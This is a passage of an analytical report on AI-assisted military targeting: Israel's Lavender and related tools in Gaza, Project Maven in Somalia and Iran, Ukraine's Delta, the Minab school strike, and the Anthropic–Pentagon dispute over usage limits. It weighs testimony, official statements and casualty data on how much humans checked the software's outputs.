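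The army may have had enough staff to check each name for longer. B. said that he did dozens of these checks a day, but sixty of them take only 20 minutes, so they can't have filled his shift. Spending an hour on every name would have taken 37,000 hours, or about 23 days for 200 analysts working eight hours a day. Kochavi said that the army's targets division had hundreds of officers and soldiers, though they had other work and some of the information would have gone out of date in the meantime. One source defended the short checks by saying that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time, which is a judgment about priorities rather than feasibility.

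A 10 percent error rate would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly listed, but if the sample contained 300 names, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. The sample also measured only whether the person on the list was affiliated with Hamas. According to B., most of the mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, who then died in his place. Checking for a male voice would not detect that a phone had passed to a brother, though it would detect one that had passed to a wife.

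The error rate probably didn't stay at 10 percent either. B. said that staff lowered the cut-off score on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of a militant brought in police and civil defence workers. A lower cut-off normally lets in more mistakes. The totals are weak evidence of this. If 90 percent of the 37,000 were militants, there would be 33,300 of them, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members. The difference may be due to members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender also marked, or to a loose definition of a militant. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute, found no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use.

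### The military's reply

In response to the April 2024 investigation, the Israeli military denied that a kill list existed. It said that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate.

The account that the IDF published in June 2024, and last updated in October 2026, is more detailed. A standing procedure binds all intelligence officers, and under it a trained analyst must identify every target and an authorised officer must approve the identification. An operational commander, who is not part of the intelligence staff, then decides whether to strike. Each strike needs its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians, so a general permission to attack a category of people would break the rules. The IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence about militants,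 and says that a person's presence in it is never enough to make that person a target. (It has nothing to do with general-purpose models in the sense of a system that takes instructions.)

Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, support this description. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes them as saying that the tools contribute only to a very preliminary stage, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room". The military also told the *Washington Post*, in a statement carried by NZ Herald, that the tools have, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

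The two sides disagree about what the software is and how people used it, and the evidence on these two points differs in quality.

On the first point, the officers' account is stronger, because senior Israelis said much the same before the controversy. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described much more than a database: a machine that learns the features of known militants, rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them, and ranks the results so that staff can set a threshold. In November 2023 a military spokesperson said that the Gospel produces targets "at a fast pace". The IDF now says that neither tool generates targets on its own. That may be true if a name becomes a target only when an analyst approves it, but then the dispute is partly about what "target" means.

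The second point is harder to settle. The IDF describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. An analyst could examine every name, as the procedures require, and still spend little time on each. The IDF could answer the charge by giving average review times or the share of Lavender's proposals that analysts rejected, but its account includes neither.

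The testimony has weaknesses too. One team of journalists found the witnesses, nobody outside the team can question them, and they disagree on dates. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. But the sources also said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one recalled that the full lists went into the tracking programs only some weeks later. If E. is right, most of the strikes on junior militants happened before the army relaxed the checks. But A. remembered the permissive rules lasting for most of his service. These differences greatly affect any estimate of how many people died because of Lavender.

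Still, the officers were describing their own conduct, so they had little reason to make it sound worse than it was, and some of them defended it. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. In December 2024 The Jerusalem Post reported that senior officers had debated whether the technology's recommendations received enough scrutiny. At least some officers probably approved targets after a check that could not have caught the most common mistakes, but it is not known how many did so or for how long.

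In 2024, Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military has a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not document when or where staff used any of the tools, or how much other intelligence they used alongside them. It concluded that if staff acted on the recommendations without sufficient scrutiny and civilians came to harm, Israel violated the laws of war. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, discusses an analysis which concludes that Lavender violates those laws.

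Human Rights Watch is less convincing when it says that outputs of this kind are impossible to check. It may be impossible to trace how Lavender calculated a score of 83, but an analyst can still judge from the intelligence on the man whether he is a militant. The army did this for several hundred names and then, according to the officers, stopped requiring it.

### Not an autonomous weapon

Even if all the testimony is true, the reported practice does not meet any of the three definitions of an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 applies only to American forces, but its wording would exclude Lavender and the Gospel because they are software at a headquarters, and unguided bombs because they do not select targets. Under the ICRC's definition, the weapon must apply force without human intervention, but here an officer marked the house and an aircrew dropped the bomb. The UN text covers only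 systems that include a weapon, which these tools do not. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, agrees that the tools are not such weapons, because a person decides on the attack and carries it out separately.

"Where's Daddy?" comes closest to meeting the definitions. A user enters hundreds of names without knowing who will go home first, or when, which resembles the ICRC's concern about weapons whose users cannot know exactly what they will strike. If the alert had sent a drone to the house without waiting for an officer, the system and the drone together would probably have met all three definitions. As reported, the alert went to a person, which makes the practice more like the single proposal in the warehouse example than the countdown.

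The UN exclusion for targets that people have determined is hard to apply to this case. A named man in a known house is a specific target, but if the officer checked only that he was a man, Lavender selected him from a population of 2.3 million, and it is odd to say that the officer determined the target. The chair's statement does not resolve this question. South Africa reads "operate together" to include functions spread across a wider set of systems. That reading might cover the software and the aircraft together, though the aircrew would still have to release the bomb.

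Gaza is therefore the strongest case for those who think that the definitions miss too much. The definitions exist largely because people fear that machines will choose whom to kill while nobody considers the individual, and B. said that he added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. Defenders of the definitions answer that such conduct, if it happened, was already illegal. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, but Human Rights Watch treats the duty to take all feasible precautions as customary law, which binds every state, and the IDF says that its own procedures include this duty. Hearing a man's voice does not verify that he is a militant. Human Rights Watch also argued in its 2026 briefing that a force that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use the resulting time pressure as an excuse.

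The defenders have the stronger legal argument. Calling Lavender a weapon would not have made a 20-second check any more unlawful. But the existing rules depend on someone finding out what the check involved, and the public learned this from anonymous officers several months after the strikes.

### Policy or software

The officers described several decisions that had little to do with AI. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for assassination, which it had previously reserved for senior commanders. It permitted many more civilian deaths per strike and chose to attack people at home. The air force's chief of staff said that "where there is an enemy", the air force no longer fired a small warning shot at the roof before a strike.

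Earlier wars allow a rough comparison, using figures that +972 collected in 2023. The daily rates follow from its totals.

| Period | Targets struck | Per day | The Gospel in use | Reported policy on homes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014, 51 days | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 | No | Systematic strikes on family homes |
| 2021, 11 days | 1,500 | 136 | Yes | Homes of junior militants not regular targets |
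| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 429 | Yes | Homes of militants of any rank |

In 2021, the Israeli army had the Gospel and an early version of a program like Lavender, but it struck targets at only a slightly higher rate than in 2014. The rate tripled in 2023, when the army had similar software but much looser targeting rules. This suggests that the rules affected the rate more than the software did, although the wars also differed in other ways, most importantly in the October 7 attack that preceded the 2023 war and the ground invasion that followed.

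The order of events supports the same conclusion. In the first five days of the war, before the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls power targets, mostly high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources said the army hit them to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. According to a more recent +972 investigation, summarised by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Agency (2026), the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet two days into the war that the army had hit 1,500 targets. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked why it was not 5,000. When Halevi replied that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu said that he did not care about targets and wanted the buildings brought down.

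B.'s remark about the limit on civilian deaths may be the best single piece of evidence. He said that when the limit dropped from 15 to five, attacking became really difficult because staff could no longer bomb a house with the whole family inside. The lower limit made this difference without any change to the software.

The army's highest limit on expected civilian deaths in a strike is still disputed. One source told +972 that the army had accepted about 300 civilian deaths to kill one brigade commander, Ayman Nofal. In 2026 a Guardian film, *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage, revived the claim that the army approved strikes expected to kill hundreds. The military firmly rejects the claim, Elisha Ben Kimon (2026) reported for the Israeli news site ynet. The article's headline quotes the reply that there is no such thing as 500 dead in one strike.

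There is also a good case that the software had an influence. Before the war, Israel did not routinely track junior militants, and B. said that the army did not know who they were. A decision to kill all of them would have had little effect without a quick way to identify them. In earlier wars, staff could build the case against each person by hand because the list held only a few dozen senior commanders. For a list of tens of thousands, the army concluded that it had to rely on automation. The software probably also affected where people died. Surveillance could link almost everyone in Gaza to a house, so it was easiest to find a man at home, where his family was.

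Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that a lower threshold for protecting civilians, combined with the speed and questionable accuracy of these systems, produces a higher death toll. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, writes that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. A list of 15,000 targets, each with its own file, looks more discriminating than an order to destroy a district.

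On balance, policy shaped the strikes more than the software did. Policy set how many civilian deaths were allowed in each strike. It also determined the software's most important settings, since people chose the cut-off score and decided how little checking was enough. The software mainly made it possible to apply that policy to tens of thousands of people. The same programs would have led to far fewer strikes with a high cut-off, an hour's review of each name and a limit of zero civilian deaths.

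### A language model trained on intercepted calls

Israel has since worked on a tool that would be a general-purpose model in the full sense. In March 2025, the Guardian and +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 was training a large language model on intercepted Palestinian communications. The Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian version, *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, mentions telephone conversations and text messages. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic.

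The evidence that this project exists is firmer than most of the evidence about Lavender. Three security sources confirmed it, and an intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had already presented himself as its leader in a public lecture. Sayedoff said the army set up a team soon after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, hoping that AI agents would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. OpenAI refused to let the unit run its model on a closed internal network, and existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. Ordinary conversations were therefore useful for training even when they had no intelligence value. After October 2023, reservists from technology companies brought the expertise the unit had lacked.

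The report does not show that the model has selected anyone for a strike. It was still being trained in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether the army had begun to use it. Smaller language models were already in use in the West Bank, where they transcribed and translated calls and flagged people whose words suggested anger at the occupation or "troublemaking". Sources said this had led to many more arrests, partly because commanders could now search the material in Hebrew and pick suspects themselves. The military declined to answer specific questions and said only that it uses technology through a rigorous process led by professionals.

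More recent accounts of Israeli systems are less specific. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, an article about the 2026 war with Iran, Colonel Rotem Bashi, commander of the military's Matzpen software unit, describes a network that gives headquarters, pilots and soldiers the same data. Such a network is different from a language model that recommends targets.

If the army does use the new model for targeting, it will be harder to test than Lavender. Lavender answers one question about each person, so staff could check a sample of several hundred answers by hand and calculate an error rate, even if they then used that rate badly. The language model is meant to answer whatever an officer asks, such as whether two people have ever met, and staff could learn little about its accuracy on one question by testing it on another. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the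 project as reservists, warned that such models often give answers that make no sense. An officer with 20 seconds would have to recognize such an answer without any other information.

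## Targeting software in Somalia, Ukraine and Iran

The United States has gone further than Israel is known to have gone in connecting a general-purpose model to its targeting software. When the two countries attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners could put questions to Claude, a model made by Anthropic, inside the Maven Smart System, the program they used to manage targets. The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 by labelling objects in drone video.

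### From labelled video to a targeting screen

The Pentagon founded Project Maven because its aircraft recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the programme, which includes several AI projects, from the Maven Smart System, the platform on which staff look at targets. The platform has roughly four layers.

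The oldest part of the software is Project Maven's original computer vision. The user's screen now shows a yellow box around each object the models find in live satellite or drone images. Analysts are supposed to confirm or correct each object's label.

Another layer brings the data together. Analysts used to carry printouts between terminals that could not exchange data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the programme, says they spent 97 percent of their time collecting information and 3 percent analysing it. The Maven Smart System shows the data on one map. In 2024, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

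A user can also click on a detected vehicle on the platform's map to see which aircraft or other weapons could hit it, ranked by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike from the same screen and then watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that this work used to take eight or nine systems.

Language models are the newest part of the platform. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude onto classified networks, and the platform's language tools were running on Claude when the Iran war began. The tools let users upload documents and ask questions about them, or build an assistant with access to a unit's own information. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision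 detections. He said they can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

CSIS judges that the platform can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. It reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This evidence is about speed, and CSIS gives no figure for the mistakes that either cell made.

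### Somalia after December 2017

Project Maven's models reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the news site The Intercept, examined how civilians fared before and after that date. Its counts come from Airwars, which records civilian harm and has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from the main figures in Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

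| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but there were so few strikes that the difference could easily be due to chance.

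The main question is therefore why the United States attacked more often. Maven may be part of the answer, since one of its aims was to find more targets, but the rules for strikes had also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Donald Bolduc, the general who then headed US special operations in Africa, said that the burden of proof for who could be attacked "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors.

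The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, within the study's "before" period. Two-year totals cannot separate the effects of the two, but monthly counts might help. A rise that began in spring 2017 would suggest the rules were the cause, while one that began in 2018 would fit Maven better. The Pentagon also does not usually disclose which strikes used AI. Bot Mutiny quotes Shabibi's concession that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible".

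The figures are more useful as evidence against the claim that AI has made strikes safer. Palantir told the investigation that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali data show no sign of this benefit, but they do not rule it out, because even more civilians might have died under the looser rules without Maven.

Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. They may have done better in Somalia, because their developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

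Even a correct detection can contribute to a mistaken attack. *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of Shabibi (2026), describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven still detected the vehicle correctly. The commander had to judge whether the people inside were fighters, which an object detector cannot determine.

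### Delta and the drone crews

Ukraine's Delta also combines many kinds of data, but it coordinates more of the fighting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* traces it to a digital map that volunteers made in 2016 for soldiers in the Donbas. It now takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, signals from acoustic sensors and electronic warfare equipment, intelligence from allies, and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Units use it to tell friend from foe, stream video with AI analysis, send secure messages and keep their drones out of each other's way. They could hardly manage their drones without a shared system, because Ukraine flies around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

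Even with this coordination, people still carry out the attack itself. A strike by one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by watching video from its camera, takes three to six people. They include someone who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, so commanders make this decision very often.

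Unlike an officer approving a line on a list, the commander of a drone crew can usually see on video what is at the target at that moment. If children walk out of a building, the crew may see them. The video doesn't guarantee a careful decision, and CSIS gives no error rate for Ukrainian crews. Delta may also affect which places the crews look at. But the amount of checking in a human decision can vary widely, even when the software is similar.

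Crews will probably do less of the work over time. Automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, and CSIS writes that Russia has come closest to a drone that can carry out a whole attack alone. CSIS expects that coordinating software like Delta will eventually also choose targets and weapons.

### One target every 86 seconds

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before the platform existed. The total later reached 13,000. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives that figure for one month into the war, while Vision of Humanity, citing Central Command, gives it as of 9 April, about 40 days in. The average after the first day was therefore about 300 to 400 targets a day.

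A thousand targets hit in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long people spent considering each target, because staff can prepare targets long before a war, and many people can work on them at once.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) relays an account of the American targeting process by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strikes. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for units. Most of this can happen months before the first missile is fired.

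The strike rate on the first day could have been the same whether people spent a full day or 15 seconds on each target. If 200 analysts had each spent a full day on every target they handled, they would have finished 1,000 targets in five days, and the missiles could still have landed 86 seconds apart. One officer approving the same list at 15 seconds a target would have taken a little over four hours.

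The later strikes may be better evidence of time pressure, since staff could not have prepared in advance for a launcher that moved after the war began. But nobody has published how many of the other 12,000 targets were on the original list. According to Axios's sources, whose account O'Connor repeats, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Washington by July that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, so the shortage by then was apparently of targets rather than speed.

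Even so, the platform seems to have shortened preparation. Cooper has said that AI can help planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Steven Feldstein, who also commented on the Israeli systems, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence on a target. Neither Feldstein nor the Pentagon has given a measured time.

### Claude's part in the planning

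Much of what the public knows about Claude's role comes from a *Washington Post* report that the Pakistani newspaper The News carried as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). According to the report, Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, and the military was still using Claude although the Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic over the terms of its use. The evidence for claims about AI in the campaign is uneven.

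| Claim | Who made it |
| --- | --- |
| Maven helped with real-time targeting and with ranking targets in Iran | Three unnamed people, in the report that The News carried |
| Most parts of the military used Claude with Maven every day | Two of those three people |
| Language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision | One unnamed official, in Manson's book, as CSIS reports |
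| Language models can find patterns in detections and help develop courses of action | Sean Batir, by name, about the platform in general |
| Commanders in the Iran war used "a variety of advanced AI tools" | Admiral Cooper, by name, in a remark that mentions no particular tool |

The named officials therefore confirm that AI helped and that language models can do this kind of work. The more specific statements about Claude in Iran depend on people outsiders cannot question.

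It is also unclear which program did what. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises the *Post* as reporting that the system, Maven, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It adds, citing *The Guardian*, that Palantir's system recommends weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Readers could easily attribute these functions to Claude, but older parts of the platform may have performed some or all of them.

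Defense One argues that Claude was an add-on to Maven, which could already combine data and assess damage before large language models existed. According to Joshi, Claude helps coordinate the other modules and models but does not recommend targets directly. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an international relations scholar and former navy intelligence officer describes a slightly larger role, writing that Claude helps planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities.

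Maven worked before Claude was added, so the platform did not need it, but Claude may still have had significant influence once officers began to use it. An interface can affect which targets people consider without recommending one. If an officer asks for the most important naval sites near a port and reads only the first ten results, the model's ranking determines which sites the officer considers, as in the ranking version of the warehouse example, where staff never opened seven of the files.

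On current evidence, Maven probably produced the candidate targets and Claude helped people search, summarise and rank them. No one has established that Claude itself picked a thousand targets. If the platform did draft legal assessments, its output was closer to the single proposal in the warehouse example, which gives an officer a target, a weapon and a legal note together. No public account describes what such an assessment looked like or how often a lawyer disagreed with it.

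### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, more than 120 of them children, and a UN fact-finding mission counts 157, including 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Defense One gives 175.

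The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base. Satellite images that Amnesty analysed show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

A stray missile is an unlikely explanation, because Amnesty found that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the base. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the UN mission concluded that the United States had targeted the building intentionally and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission found reasonable grounds to think that the United States had committed a war crime by directing the strike at a civilian object. Anzalone quotes a finding about a different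 crime, launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission also examined a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, so the two findings may concern different strikes.

People can deliberately aim at a building and be wrong about what it is. The mission's conclusion about where the missiles were aimed is therefore compatible with the most common explanation in the press, that the planners thought the school was still part of the base.

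The evidence that old data played a part is fairly strong. People briefed on the military's investigation told *The New York Times*, as relayed by Middle East Eye, that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. People involved in the internal review told *Bloomberg*, as relayed by EconoTimes, that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. These sources are unnamed, but their accounts agree with each other and with the satellite images, which anyone with access to them can check. If the record dated from before the wall was built, it was at least nine years out of date.

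The same *Bloomberg* sources said that the Maven Smart System recommended the site for attack on the first day. Maven may have ranked the site highly by combining several kinds of evidence, or it may only have copied an entry from the intelligence agency's database onto a list. In either case, the software seems to have passed on a mistake people had made in the records. A better tool might have detected that the label no longer matched recent pictures, or warned that nobody had confirmed the label for years. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries "rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features" in AI tools and so do not get them.

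None of these accounts describes anything Claude wrote about the school. Defense One mentions a Pentagon logistics programmer who told a local news outlet that the department had brought a Claude-based system into many core decisions, but the programmer was talking about general use.

Human checking also failed, which may be the most serious fault. The wall was a good reason for an analyst to look again, although it was not enough to show that the building was a school. The United States chose when the war would start, so it had time to check any target on its opening list. *Bloomberg*'s sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, which *Bloomberg* linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

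*Defense One* concludes that Maven let targeting move faster than people could verify the data. That may be true of the final review. *Bloomberg* reported that work on target lists that once took hours took minutes, and a shorter review gives people fewer chances to notice a problem. But speed on the opening day cannot explain why nobody corrected the record in the nine or more years before it, and it is not obvious that speed explains the missing specialists either.

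People can also make this kind of mistake without AI. O'Connor compares Minab with the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the overwhelmed crew of the US warship *Vincennes*, which killed 290 people. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and AI that copies existing routines can make the same errors faster. We can't tell from Minab how accurate the first day's list was overall. If it was the only wrong entry in 1,000, the error rate would be 0.1 percent, but nobody has published how many other entries were wrong.

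The Pentagon could settle some of this. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported in July that members of Congress wanted the findings. Congressman Jason Crow asked for them again in October. O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had not released them as of 26 November. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

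It is still not known who approved the strike, what that person saw on the screen and for how long, or whether anybody checked the site against the no-strike list. O'Connor mentions media reports of ignored warnings but doesn't say who gave the warnings or what they were about.

### Classifying the systems

None of the systems, as these reports describe their use, clearly meets a definition of an autonomous weapon. The table applies the wording of Directive 3000.09 to the Ukrainian systems by analogy.

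| System | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | UN text | What would change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maven's image recognition | Outside, since it is not a weapon | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Sending detections straight to a weapon that attacks them |
| Maven Smart System with Claude | Probably outside | Not autonomous, because a person orders the strike | Probably excluded, if people determined the target | Issuing strike orders without approval |
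| Cruise missile fired at set coordinates | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Excluded, if people determined the target | Letting it search for another target |
| Delta | Probably outside | Not autonomous | Probably not autonomous | Sending drones to attack without a commander's decision |
| Ukrainian drone with target recognition | Semi-autonomous if an operator picks the target | Not autonomous on the same condition | Excluded on the same condition | Letting it pick a target after losing its radio link |

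The Maven Smart System is the hardest to classify because a user can find a target and order a strike on the same screen. But a cruise missile can work without Maven, since staff can give it coordinates in other ways. Maven is therefore probably not part of the weapon system or covered by the directive.

Bot Mutiny reports The Intercept's view that the UN definition leaves out software like Maven because one system must both select and strike a target. This is a little too simple, since the later UN wording, "operate together", might allow the platform and a missile to count as one system. The combination falls outside the definition mainly because of the human decision. If an officer accepts a building from Maven's list without looking into it, it is as unclear as it was in Gaza whether that officer has determined the target.

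Minab is a strong example for critics of the definitions, because software reportedly recommended a school as a target and no definition of an autonomous weapon covered that software. CSIS would extend the definition to software that commands weapons, but this might not have saved the school. A reviewer who tested Maven before the war could have found that it copied database entries perfectly, and the entry for the school would still have been wrong. To have a good chance of catching the problem, the reviewer would also have needed to check how old the records were and what the platform showed users about their age.

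The duty to verify targets applies more directly. Amnesty argues, without relying on any theory about AI, that the strike points to a failure to take feasible precautions. But, as in Gaza, outsiders can rarely see how targets were checked.

### Records that would show a real check

A signature or a click proves only that somebody approved a target. To find out whether the approval could have changed the result, an investigator would want the history of the information behind it, including when someone last confirmed what the building was and on what evidence. For Minab, that history might quickly show whether everyone relied on one old label. Several documents that repeat the same label would not count as separate confirmation.

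The investigator would also want to know what the approving officer could see and what the officer opened. Because so much of the work happens on the Maven Smart System, the platform could in principle log whether someone looked at a recent picture of the building, consulted the no-strike list or read a warning. The time an officer spent on a file is useful evidence but easy to misread. An officer may leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it, while ten seconds may be enough if two other analysts spent a week on the target and the officer has read their conclusions.

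Rejections are more informative than approvals. If staff approved all 1,000 targets on a list, the list may have been excellent, or the staff may not have properly checked it. Notes showing that they removed 40 targets, and why, would be evidence that the review had some effect. During an exercise, a commander could also plant a few known errors, such as a clinic still labelled as a military site, and record how many the reviewers find. The record should also show who had the authority to stop a strike and whether they included specialists in civilian harm.

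Finally, someone has to compare the approvals with what the strikes hit. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", and that without those checks a military cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

The US military can reconstruct a targeting decision in detail when it chooses to. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* describes a secret investigation into a 2018 strike in Somalia. The investigation blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced. The investigator still cleared the team, concluding that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement.

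## The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits from its terms, which barred the Pentagon from using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare". The next day, the United States attacked Iran with Claude on its targeting platform. The limit on warfare is function-based, like the official definitions of autonomous weapons, but it governs how a model is used, so it could apply to Claude even if no one showed that Claude was part of a weapon system.

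### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's terms always contained the two limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept these two.

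In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also called for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He described fully autonomous weapons as ones that take people out of the loop "entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but he objected to them for now because today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them and the necessary guardrails do not exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work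 with the Pentagon on reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The Pentagon rejected a ban on this use because it objected to a company imposing one. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

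The two sides also disagreed about how much protection the word "lawful" gives. Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would not rule out that practice or autonomous weapons, which US policy does not ban. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon could let Claude run such a weapon once it had passed the reviews in Directive 3000.09.

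### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows use for "all lawful purposes". It adds that the Pentagon will not let the system "independently direct autonomous weapons" when law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

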